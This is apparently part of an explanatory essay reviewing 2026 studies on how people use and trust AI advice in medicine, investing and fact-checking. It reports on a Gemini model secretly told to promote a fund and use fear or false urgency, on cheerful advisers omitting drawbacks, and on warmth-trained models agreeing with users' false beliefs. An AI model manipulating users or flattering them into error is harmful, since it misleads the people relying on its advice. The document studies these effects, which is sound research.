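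Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, compared decisions with correct answers. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right level of care for each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

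The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a different model (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+), and the control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National Health Service's. Participants chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

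| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their usual sources | More often than people using the models | No detectable difference from people using the models |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using models, so at most about 48% of the control group named one. The models therefore contained far more medical knowledge than either group had, but using them made people worse at identifying the problem and no better at deciding what to do about it.

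The models' advantage was much smaller in choosing the level of care. Even with the full scenario, they were right only 56.3% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so people who followed them perfectly would still have made many mistakes.

### Why a competent model need not make a competent pair

A model working alone received the whole scenario, while a model working with a participant received only what that person typed. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read, the participant's first message left out important information. In seven of those 16, the participant supplied more symptoms later. Across all the study's conversations, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of cases, well below their scores when working alone.

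People then failed to use many of the right suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were on the doctors' list. Of the conditions in people's final answers, 38.7% were on the list, which is little better than picking from the models' suggestions at random. Steyvers and colleagues found that people also had trouble telling a model's right answers to exam questions from its wrong ones.

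We can estimate the two losses with the formula from the first section. The model's accuracy, p, fell from about 95% to 69% when a participant had to describe the case. The share of right answers that people accepted, a, was at most about half. If people had described every case perfectly but accepted suggestions as before, they would have named a relevant condition about 47% of the time (0.95 × 0.5). If they had instead accepted 90% of the right suggestions but described the cases no better, they would have reached about 62% (0.69 × 0.9). Fixing both would have brought them to about 85%. These estimates are rough because they ignore people who thought of a relevant condition on their own.

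The models also contributed to the failures. Two people gave GPT-4o similar descriptions of a brain bleed, with a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, a detail a doctor would have asked about.

Bean and colleagues did not vary the models' style, so their experiment can't show how much style affected the results. Two participants seemed to treat the model like a person when they explained their decisions, and one remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident". But many participants also left out the models' correct suggestions, a form of underreliance, so simply making people more suspicious of chatbots would not have solved the problem.

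People who used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends or family for medical purposes, even though they had been no better at choosing the level of care and worse at identifying the conditions. Users of the other two models showed no such difference.

Bean and colleagues had models play the patient, which a developer might do to find these problems at lower cost. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and they did well on different scenarios than real people did.

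### Evidence from newer systems

Doctors don't expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) attributes results like Bean's to a "preformulation gap", which doctors close by taking a history. It cites a 1975 study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients.

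Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested whether a model diagnoses more accurately when it asks users questions. In the study, 13,917 Fitbit app users described their own symptoms to a system built on Google's Gemini. One version, based on Gemini 2.0 Flash, let users lead the conversation, as most chatbots do. Four others interviewed users before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their lists were about 28% more accurate on average.

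For each of the 517 users who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, clinicians checked whether the system's top five suggestions included it. The system did better than other clinicians who read the same conversations, though those clinicians could not ask questions. This is good evidence that interviews can reduce the information lost between user and model. But Breda and colleagues did not measure what users decided to do, so people might still ignore or misunderstand a better list.

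Newer products can also misjudge the level of care when no user is involved. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested OpenAI's health service on two versions of each of 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. According to *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, the service recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours for more than half of the emergencies, instead of sending the patient to an emergency department.

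The recommendations also changed in borderline cases if the scenario mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. The odds of a shift were about 12 times as high (plausible range 4 to 37), and most shifts were towards less urgent care. Bean's participants already tended to underestimate how urgent their scenarios were. If they had also understated the urgency when describing their symptoms to a model, its advice might have confirmed their mistake.

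## A cheerful financial adviser that gave worse guidance

Lay readers had trouble grading medical answers, but none of those experiments varied the model's manner, so we can't tell from them what effect it had. *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared two chatbot personalities on how well people chose stocks with each and how much they liked it. People preferred the personality that came with worse choices, although the difference in choices could easily be due to chance.

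### How the study worked

The adviser ran on Llama-3.1 8B, a small Meta model far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Students in the UK and Japan each played an investor whom the researchers had designed with financial experts. One of these investors, Jason Matthews, is a cautious planner who wants shares that look cheap for what the company is worth, pay regular dividends and hold up when the economy is weak.

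1. The adviser interviewed the participant to find out what the investor wanted, and summarised the answers.
2. The participant discussed four stocks with the adviser, one at a time.
3. The participant ranked the stocks by how likely they would be to buy them as that investor, and answered a questionnaire about the adviser.
4. The participant repeated the process with a second version of the adviser.

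The model often got investors' preferences wrong in the interview. Its accuracy across the three investors in the study was 70%, compared with 85% for a human expert. It did worst with the risk-taking investor, where its accuracy was 53% and the expert's was 89%.

Experts had also ranked the four stocks for each investor. To compare a participant's ranking with theirs, Takayanagi and colleagues used Spearman's rho, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

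ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n·(n² − 1))

n is the number of stocks and d is the difference between a stock's positions in the two rankings. With four stocks, the formula simplifies to 1 − Σd²/10. The experts' ranking for Jason in the table comes from a poster about the study by Takayanagi and colleagues, and the two participants are invented.

| Stock | Experts | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|---|
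| Coca-Cola | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Walmart | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Sum of squared differences | | 2 | 12 |
| Rho | | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Participant A swapped the top two stocks and still scores 0.8. Participant B favored Amazon, the experts' last choice, and scores slightly below 0, the average for random rankings. Rho measures how well the choices suited the investor, so a low score doesn't mean the stocks lost money.

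### The extroverted and the conscientious adviser

The personality comparison used valid data from 31 participants. One version of the adviser was extroverted (outgoing and enthusiastic) and the other was conscientious (careful and thorough).

| Measure | Extroverted | Conscientious | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rho | 0.12 | 0.26 | None reported |
| Intention to use the adviser, out of 7 | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |
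| Emotional trust, out of 7, among people whose preferences the adviser had captured well | 5.24 | 4.71 | 0.034 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | No detectable difference | No detectable difference | |

Emotional trust is about feeling comfortable depending on the adviser. It differed detectably only in the group whose preferences the adviser had captured well.

People did not detectably trust the extroverted adviser's competence more, but they were keener to use it. A pleasant manner could therefore do harm without making any answer more believable, because people who can choose between advisers may return to the worse one. A developer who chose a personality by asking users which adviser they would use again would have picked the extroverted one.

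The study provides less evidence about reliance. Rho measures how closely people's rankings matched the experts', not how closely they followed the adviser's opinions, so a low score could mean that people followed bad guidance or that they got too little useful information.

### How positive wording can crowd out drawbacks

Takayanagi and colleagues counted words in the two advisers' replies to look for an explanation. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer words that express uncertainty, and it tended to omit the stocks' drawbacks. The instruction to be outgoing seems to have changed which facts the model mentioned as well as how it worded them.

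An adviser can mislead without stating anything false. In the study's example dialogue, a user worries that Amazon is sensitive to economic swings, and the adviser replies that its cloud business is less affected by them. That may be true, but the experts rated Amazon 0 out of 3 as a match for Jason. He could hear several accurate points in Amazon's favour without learning that it didn't suit him.

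Omitting drawbacks is especially harmful when people have to rank options. If an adviser praises all four stocks, each may sound like a reasonable purchase, but the user learns little about which to rank first. With a single stock, the same enthusiasm might just make the user too eager to buy.

The word counts fit this explanation but don't prove it. Keeping up a personality might also make a small model reason less well. Researchers could test this by adding the missing drawbacks to the extrovert's replies while keeping the cheerful tone. If the model's reasoning had also suffered, this would only partly fix the advice.

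In a related study, *Beyond Turing Test* (2024), investors made accurate trading decisions from neutral summaries, but analyses that argued for a position may have made their decisions less accurate. A strong tone also swayed professionals more than plain analysis did, so experience in finance may not protect people from emphatic wording.

### A personalised adviser and a generic one

In a companion experiment, Takayanagi and colleagues compared a personalised adviser, which used the results of its interview, with a generic one, which did not. Average rho was 0.31 with the personalised adviser and 0.11 with the generic one, but participants answered the questionnaire almost the same way for both.

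Personalisation seemed to help only when the interview had gone well. Average rho was 0.48 among people whose preferences the adviser had identified correctly and −0.23 among those whose preferences it had got wrong. But the interview's success was not randomly assigned. People who understood their investor well may have both explained his wishes more clearly and ranked the stocks better.

### How firm the result is

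Takayanagi and colleagues report no significance test for the gap between 0.12 and 0.26, but we can estimate how large a gap chance could produce. When people rank four items at random, rho has a standard deviation of about 0.58. If participants' scores varied by about that much, the difference between two averages of 31 people would have a standard error of about 0.15, which is about as large as the gap. The comparison may be somewhat more precise because each person used both advisers, but the gap would normally have to be about twice as large to confidently rule out chance. By the same estimate, chance could also explain the gap between the personalised and generic advisers.

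The evidence that participants preferred the extrovert is stronger. However, the questionnaire had seven single-question items, and the researchers did not correct for running several tests. If the personalities made no difference, seven independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 30% of the time. A strict correction lowers the threshold to about 0.007. The result for intention to use meets it (p = 0.005), but the result for emotional trust doesn't, and it comes from only part of the sample.

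One of the reported averages is 5.46, which 31 whole-number ratings can't produce. The closest possible averages are 5.45 and 5.48, so some participants' answers may be missing from the comparison.

The study is decent evidence that people preferred the cheerful adviser, but weak evidence that it led them to worse choices. The safest reading is that they preferred it even though it gave them no detectable advantage. The role-play further limits what the study can show, because a student playing Jason has little reason to look for drawbacks and loses nothing by ranking Amazon first.

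### Changing the style while keeping the evidence

If missing drawbacks explain the worse choices, changing the adviser's style while keeping the evidence the same should have little effect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) tested nearly this with a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They recruited 240 Americans who had invested in the stock market to rank three pharmaceutical companies, discuss them with an adviser that argued for a preassigned ranking, and then rank them again.

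The adviser matched its style to personality for half of the participants, so highly extroverted people got exclamation marks and emojis. Separately, it tied its arguments to details of participants' lives, such as their job, income and household, for half of all participants. Two AI judges checked the conversations and found that the adviser used about the same amount of the available evidence with and without each kind of personalisation.

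| | Changed their ranking | Trust in the adviser's performance, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain style | 40.8% | 5.32 |
| Matched style | 53.3% | 5.33 |
| Arguments not tailored | 35.0% | 5.25 |
| Arguments tailored to the person's life | 59.2% | 5.41 |

Matching the style changed neither trust nor willingness to return to the adviser. It may have made people slightly more likely to change their ranking, but that difference was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests, and their rankings moved no closer to the adviser's. Tailored arguments did move people's rankings towards the adviser's, again without detectably changing their trust.

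This fits the idea that style does harm mainly by changing content. But matching a person's style is different from being cheerful to everyone, and participants noticed the matched style much less than the tailored arguments. Each participant also had only one adviser, while the students could compare two. All three stocks were reasonable choices, so the experiment measured influence but not whether anyone chose badly.

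Style can still affect how people judge the same recommendation. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *Trustworthy FinAInce*, asked 285 Americans to rate advice on decisions such as paying off credit card debt. Each recommendation came in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online community. People rated the planner's style as clearer, safer and more knowledgeable than the AI's, by 0.14 to 0.33 standard deviations. Style affected more of the ratings than labels naming the source did.

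The chatty, anecdotal community style most resembles the cheerful adviser. People rated it lower than the AI style for acknowledging risks, but worried less that it was misleading or could cause financial harm. Both effects were small, but they suggest that readers aren't necessarily warier of advice that seems to cover risk less. However, the researchers could not fully separate style from content. Annotators found potentially important extra information in five of the eight sets of answers, mostly in the community versions.

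### When money is at stake

People don't ignore a model when the stakes are real, though they might be more careful. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on how the portfolio performed. Participants then saw either an aggressive portfolio generated by GPT-4 Turbo or a conservative one generated by GPT-4o, and could revise their own.

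About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over into people's final portfolios. For the measures of risk and return that changed, the share was 28% to 40%. If one recommendation puts 50 percentage points more into risky products, we might expect people's own portfolios to differ by about 14 to 20 points. A short paragraph explaining the recommendation had no detectable effect on how far people followed it. A model's recommendation can matter a good deal even to people who only partly follow it, which makes it more worrying if a personality changes the recommendation.

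In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found that conversation itself can add to a model's influence. They had people split a hypothetical sum between a stable fund and a risky one. Some talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to promote one fund, and others read cards that favoured one. People who talked to the model were more likely than those who read the cards to switch to favouring the promoted fund. They were also more likely to stake a small bonus on their chosen strategy, believing they could lose some of it.

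Some participants talked to a version of Gemini told to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. These instructions made people who already leaned towards the promoted fund more likely to strengthen their view, but did not detectably increase switching or betting. The one-sided case that both versions made may explain most of Gemini's influence. But the control group read cards instead of chatting with a neutral adviser, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the model's manner from that of its arguments or of having a conversation.

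Highly rated advisers don't necessarily influence decisions either. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a donation decision with real money at stake after talking to an AI or another person, or after getting no advice. They rated the AI advisers as more trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, but donations did not detectably differ between the three groups. The students' preference for an extroverted adviser may likewise be a poor predictor of what they would do with their own savings.

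### What stronger models recommend

Current models give better financial advice than Llama-3.1 8B could. In *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 Americans wrote requests for help with saving and investing. The researchers gave these to GPT-5.2 and simulated what would happen if people followed its advice throughout their lives. Most would move closer to what standard economic theory recommends, with more savings and more money in diversified funds. Two other models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Terra, gave similar results.

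The advice was weaker where it had to fit someone's circumstances. GPT-5.2 often relied on round numbers and simple rules, and its advice led to sharp cuts in spending after a job loss even when people had enough savings to avoid them. *One Size Fits None* found that GPT-4o similarly relied on simple rules when it advised 1,000 invented clients.

Part of the problem was what people wrote. When Choukhmane and colleagues replaced the participants' requests with a structured prompt that described each person's finances, GPT-5.2 relied less on simple rules and handled changes in income better. The students' adviser also did better when it had understood the investor, so a thorough interview may help users more than any change of personality.

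## Wrong answers from a friendly chatbot when users could check them

The students who chose stocks had only the adviser to rely on. Most people who use a chatbot can also search the web or ask a second chatbot, and a wrong answer does little harm if they catch it. Two experiments from 2026 gave people wrong answers in a friendlier or a plainer manner, along with ways to check them. The friendlier manner raised trust in one experiment and probably raised agreement in the other, but neither experiment showed that friendliness makes people especially likely to believe errors.

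### False health claims from a chatty assistant

In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list, and the assistant's reply included false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

The assistant, called Aida, gave scripted replies rather than ones written by a language model, according to a report in the Russian newspaper Век, *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026). The more conversational version greeted people, made small talk, referred back to details from earlier in the chat and displayed its replies letter by letter, as if someone were typing. The less conversational version did none of this. The false claims stayed on the screen for about eight seconds.

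The researchers also randomly assigned each person one of four ways to check the information:

- no way to check it
- a small icon warning that it might be wrong
- a button they could press to check it
- a button they had to press before they could continue

People who used the more conversational version of the assistant trusted it more and found its false information more credible, according to Penn State's account (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). The warning icon made almost no difference. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and just 61 of the 122 people with the optional button did so.

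The abstract and the university's account give the direction of these effects, but not their size or the number of people who believed the claim about ginger. People can find a claim more credible when a chatty assistant makes it and still think it is probably false.

People who pressed the optional button may already have been suspicious, so their lower trust doesn't prove that checking made them sceptical. The required button is a better test because people were randomly assigned to press it.

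A larger gap in the experiment is that every participant received false information. A conversational manner might raise trust in true and false claims equally, or it might make false claims especially hard to spot. Liao and Sundar could not distinguish these possibilities without a group that received accurate answers.

### Seeming less like a machine

Liao and Sundar attribute the higher trust to a weaker "negative machine heuristic", the mental shortcut of assuming that machines are mechanical, can't detect emotions and can't make subjective judgements. People were less inclined to see the assistant this way when it chatted, and those who saw it as less machine-like trusted it more.

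People also stereotype machines positively, as more objective and accurate than humans. Век reports that the conversational manner did not strengthen this stereotype. The chatty assistant seemed less cold but no more accurate, which resembles the students' view of the extroverted financial adviser. Checking the answers mainly affected the positive stereotype, by making the assistant seem less accurate.

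If this account is right, checking lowers trust for a separate reason and leaves the effect of a chatty manner in place. People who have checked an answer might still trust a chatty assistant more than a plain one that made the same mistake.

The evidence for the negative machine heuristic is weaker than the evidence that the conversational manner raised trust. The researchers controlled how the assistant talked but could only measure what people then thought about machines. Someone who came to trust the assistant for another reason might also have rated it as less mechanical. In an earlier conference abstract with the same design and number of participants, Liao and Sundar instead explained the effect by saying that a conversational assistant feels more like a real person in the conversation. Both explanations could be true, but the change suggests that the data don't clearly favour one.

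The conversational version also combined several features, including greetings, a typing effect and references to earlier messages, so a developer who wanted to reduce unwarranted trust wouldn't know from this experiment which to remove. Small talk is purely a matter of style, but remembering what someone said earlier could be a reasonable sign of ability.

### A warm chatbot with the web open

In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, who also ran the flood-budget experiment, gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot. The chatbot was built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, a model much weaker than the best of late 2026. About half of the participants had a warm version and the rest had a neutral one. For each person, the chatbot's first answer was right on three questions and wrong on the other three.

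The researchers prepared these first answers in advance. To keep the content the same, they had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers, and then gave every rewrite the same opening and a similar friendly ending. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, and the wrong one was Asian elephants. The wrong answer might look like this in the neutral style:

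> Asian elephants were the first non-primate animals to show mirror self-recognition, in a 2006 study.

And like this in the warm style:

> Amazing question! 🐘 Asian elephants were the first non-primate animals to show mirror self-recognition, in a fascinating 2006 study! ✨ I'd love to explore animal minds further with you!

The researchers used the opening "Amazing question!", and the rest is invented to illustrate their format. The real answers also included links to sources.

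Participants rated the warm chatbot 5.66 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.78. Even the neutral chatbot scored above the midpoint, so the experiment compared a very friendly chatbot with a fairly friendly one. Comparing the warm chatbot with a colder one might have produced a larger effect.

Participants could send the chatbot more messages, press a button that opened Google's search results, or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

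### Who checked

Most people either always visited other web pages or never did. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited at least one page outside AI tools on every question, 63 did so on none, and 54 did so on only some. Yet when Yazan and colleagues asked people how they had decided whether to trust the chatbot, 115 described checking only under certain conditions. Some of them may have varied their use of AI tools instead, but people may also overestimate how selective they are.

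Warmth did not predict whether people visited other pages, asked another AI or sent the chatbot a message, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

People were also about as likely to visit non-AI pages when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. That is understandable, because someone who could recognise a wrong answer would have less need to check it. They visited such pages more often when they thought a question was too hard for the chatbot. But they were also much less likely to accept a right answer to those questions, so their suspicion sometimes made them rely on the chatbot too little.

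People who trusted chatbots less were much more likely to visit non-AI pages. Yazan and colleagues treat this trust as an attitude people already had, but they measured it after the six questions. Someone who checked and found three errors would probably trust chatbots less by the end, so low trust may have been a result of checking as well as a cause.

Participants in this experiment may have checked the chatbot's answers more than people usually do. The search button was next to the chatbot, and participants knew that the extension was recording their visits. Many others had dropped out when they learned that they had to install it, so those who stayed may not behave like ordinary users.

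### What warmth did to agreement

People agreed more with the warm chatbot when it was wrong, and Yazan and colleagues conclude from this that warmth increases overreliance. The table lists this result with the other estimates for warmth.

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A log-odds estimate of 0.72 means the odds are about twice as high (e^0.72 ≈ 2.1). For someone with a 40% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot, this would raise the chance to about 58%.

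| Outcome | Effect of warmth in log-odds | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong | +0.72 | 2.1 | 0.030 |
| Agreed with the chatbot when it was right | +0.66 | 1.9 | 0.057 |
| Agreed with the chatbot, all questions | +0.47 | 1.6 | 0.077 |
| Answered correctly when the chatbot was wrong | −0.29 | 0.7 | 0.347 |
| Answered correctly, all questions | +0.18 | 1.2 | 0.225 |

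The estimates in the first two rows differ by only 0.06, and the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.5. One p-value is just below the usual threshold of 0.05 and the other just above it, but this doesn't show that warmth affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently. The data fit a general increase in agreement very well, although they can't rule out a larger increase for wrong answers.

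Yazan and colleagues suggest that such a pull might exist because other sources are more likely to contradict the chatbot when it is wrong, and a friendly tone could tip an uncertain person towards the chatbot. This is plausible, but the effect should then be clearly larger for wrong answers, and the experiment did not show that.

A general increase in agreement would have very different consequences from an increase specific to wrong answers. As an invented example, suppose that people accept 80% of the neutral chatbot's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, and that half of those who reject a wrong answer find the right one. With the effects in the first two rows, people would accept about 89% of the warm chatbot's right answers and 58% of its wrong ones.

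| Whose answers people see | Chatbot right 50% of the time | Chatbot right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 55% of final answers right | 75% |
| Warm chatbot, if warmth raises agreement with all answers | 55% | 82% |
| Warm chatbot, if warmth raises agreement only with wrong answers | 51% | 74% |

By the formula in the first section, users who agree more often with all of a chatbot's answers do better if the chatbot is accurate enough, while users who agree more often only with its wrong answers always do worse. In the experiment, people with the warm chatbot answered slightly more questions correctly overall, though chance could easily explain the difference. That result fits a general increase in agreement better, but not by enough to rule out an increase only for wrong answers.

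When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not detectably lower people's accuracy, but this is weak evidence that warmth was harmless. Each question had four options, so some people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer would have picked another wrong one. If warmth persuades them to accept the chatbot's answer instead, agreement rises while accuracy stays the same. Any effect on accuracy is therefore likely to be smaller than the effect on agreement, and harder to detect. The plausible effects range from cutting the odds of a correct answer by more than half to raising them by about a third.

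Even the increase in agreement is uncertain. Yazan and colleagues had predicted that warmth would raise agreement with the chatbot's answers in general, but the estimate for all questions, which tests this most directly, had a p-value of 0.077. They also adjusted for trust, confidence and how hard people thought each question was for the chatbot, all of which they measured after people had seen its answers. If warmth affected any of these, the adjustment could hide part of warmth's effect or distort it.

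The flood-budget experiment gives another reason for caution, because warmth made the assistant slightly less persuasive there. Warmth may help a chatbot more when people want a quick fact than when it is arguing against experts. Alternatively, the true effect may be small in both cases, and chance may have pushed the two results in opposite directions.

Few people seemed aware of the chatbot's manner. Only seven mentioned it when they explained their decisions, and four of them saw it as a bad sign. One noted that the chatbot was often wrong "despite its very cheerful and enthusiastic demeanor".

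### Why searching the web did not help more

People who visited more non-AI pages were no more accurate. The questions made searching the web unusually difficult, so this result doesn't show that searching is useless.

Yazan and colleagues had planned to use questions that earlier models had answered badly, but newer models could answer most of them. They therefore wrote five of the six questions themselves, looking for topics on which sources disagree. For each question, they used the most common misleading answer in the search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so someone who looked it up could easily find a page that agreed with the chatbot.

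One question was which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The researchers' answer was Colombia, and the chatbot's wrong answer was Venezuela, which Wikipedia's article on very biodiverse countries also ranked above Colombia. Another was when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The researchers counted France in 2009 as right and Estonia in 2000 as wrong, but acknowledge that Estonia would be right under a slightly different reading. Participants did worst on this question. Some of the agreement counted as overreliance may therefore have come from people who checked carefully and found reasonable support for the chatbot's answer.

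These questions are a poor guide to how well searching catches simple mistakes, such as a wrong date that every reliable page contradicts. But they may be more like the mistakes future models will make. As models stop making simple mistakes, a larger share of the rest may come from conflicting or misleading sources, and a quick search is least likely to expose those mistakes.

People who consulted other AI tools more often were more accurate, and Yazan and colleagues recommend this as a way to check answers. The evidence for that advice is weak, because participants were no more accurate on the questions where they consulted more AI tools than usual. Those who generally consulted more may simply have been better at this kind of task. A second AI can also repeat the first one's mistake if both rely on the same misleading page.

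Knowing how chatbots work may have helped. People who said they were more familiar with terms such as "hallucination" and "token" were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, even though they were not detectably more likely to check. They may have been better at judging what they found.

### What a checking tool needs to do

Liao and Sundar's button lowered trust in false claims, but searching the web did not make Yazan's participants more accurate. These results are compatible because the button showed people whether evidence supported the assistant's claims, while people searching the web had to decide which of several pages to believe.

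The experiments also measured different outcomes. Trusting a false claim less is an improvement, but Yazan's participants had to replace the wrong answer with the right one. That was also the difficulty with the hedged exam answers.

Reminders to check AI answers seem to do little. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, the warning icon hardly affected trust. Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, tested whether similar cues would lead people to check. They showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections and measured which ones they would choose to verify. Neither disclaimers nor cited sources made people more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely. People were more likely to choose to verify an answer they already doubted.

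It can be sensible to skip checking an answer that cites a credible source, if the source supports it. But a chatbot can cite a credible source for a claim the source doesn't make, and the link would then reassure users when they most need to check it.

Surveys can make the problem look smaller than it is. In a survey of more than 2,000 patients by Merck Manuals, a medical publisher, nine in ten of those who used AI said they took steps to verify its information, according to TechTarget's *90% of patients re-check AI chatbot health info with other sources*. But few chatbot users in Yun and Bickmore's survey had done so. Someone who has checked a few answers can truthfully say they verify what a chatbot tells them, so these surveys don't measure how often people check any particular answer. Half of the people with Liao and Sundar's optional button didn't press it, even though checking took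 one click.

A required check solves this problem but creates others. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of messages in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking. Requiring a click for nearly every message would annoy users, who might soon press the button without reading the result. Liao and Sundar's experiment was too short to show whether this would happen.

The checking tool would also make mistakes. Liao and Sundar knew their assistant's claims were false, and they did not test the button on accurate information. Suppose a real chatbot gives 1,000 answers, 950 right and 50 wrong, and a tool flags 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. If people check every answer, they see 40 correct warnings and 95 false alarms, so about 70% of the warnings are mistaken. If they check half the answers at random, they see only 20 correct warnings.

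If a tool were accurate enough to avoid this problem, the developer could use it to check answers and have the chatbot correct errors before users saw them. This would help people who never press a button. A visible check would still be useful when the tool finds conflicting evidence it can't resolve, as with the question about internet access. It could then show the user what the sources disagree about instead of declaring the answer true or false.

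Until such tools are reliable, developers could require a check only when a mistake would do serious harm, for example before someone changes the dose of a medicine. They could also give the chatbot a plainer manner in those conversations. Liao and Sundar see no problem with a friendly chatbot writing a poem or a joke, but they worry about the same friendliness in health advice. Their results support some caution, although neither experiment shows how much harm a plainer manner would prevent.

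## Training a model to sound warm made it less accurate

In the two experiments with checkable answers, the researchers decided in advance whether the chatbot's first answers would be right, so its manner could only affect what people believed. But developers often make a model friendlier by training it further, which might also change how often it is right. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) compares five models with versions trained to sound warmer. The warm versions' error rate was about 7 percentage points higher on plain questions and about 12 points higher when the user mentioned feeling sad. No users took part, so the experiment didn't measure whether people trusted the models.

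### How the models learned to sound warm

The researchers took 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of chats that ChatGPT users donated. They sampled equally from factual, creative, technical, advice and other conversations, and from ones in which ChatGPT refused a request. Otherwise, the models might have learned to be warm on only one kind of task, or to stop refusing harmful requests.

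GPT-4o then rewrote the 3,667 replies in these conversations to sound warmer, with instructions to keep the meaning and facts exactly the same. The researchers wanted more expressions of empathy, words such as "we", informal phrasing and validation of the user.

The researchers fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o. All five date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Warmth rose quickly during the first two passes through the training conversations and then levelled off, so the researchers tested the versions from the end of the second pass. Human raters confirmed that these versions sounded warmer than the originals.

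Some of the warm models' mistakes were serious. When a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, the original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model began "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that declassified documents supported the idea that he had escaped, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026) quotes another warm reply, which suggested that coughing can provide relief during a heart attack.

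### How many more errors they made

Each model answered the same questions from four tests, in its own words. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements.

| Test | What it covers | Rise in errors after warmth training, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical exam questions, reworded as if someone were asking about a relative | 8.6 |
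| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General facts | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tests, Ibrahim and colleagues estimate that training models to sound warm raised their error rates by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, and errors became about 60% more common on average.

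The researchers then added a sentence about the user to each question, a false belief, or both.

| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The accuracy gap between the warm and original models didn't detectably change when users expressed anger, happiness or closeness to the model. In the paper's example, a user writes that they feel down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

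Sycophancy explains only part of the 11-point gap in errors when users stated a false belief. The warm models already made 7.4 points more errors when the user stated no belief, so the false belief widened the gap by only about 3.6 points.

The abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points, which the University of Oxford repeats without the averages. That range can't describe typical results, because the average increase in errors on plain questions was 7.4 points, below the bottom of the range. The paper doesn't explain the range, which probably describes the worst combinations of model, test and added sentence. In a chart that averages over the tests, the scale extends to a drop of about 25 points for Qwen but only about 6 for GPT-4o.

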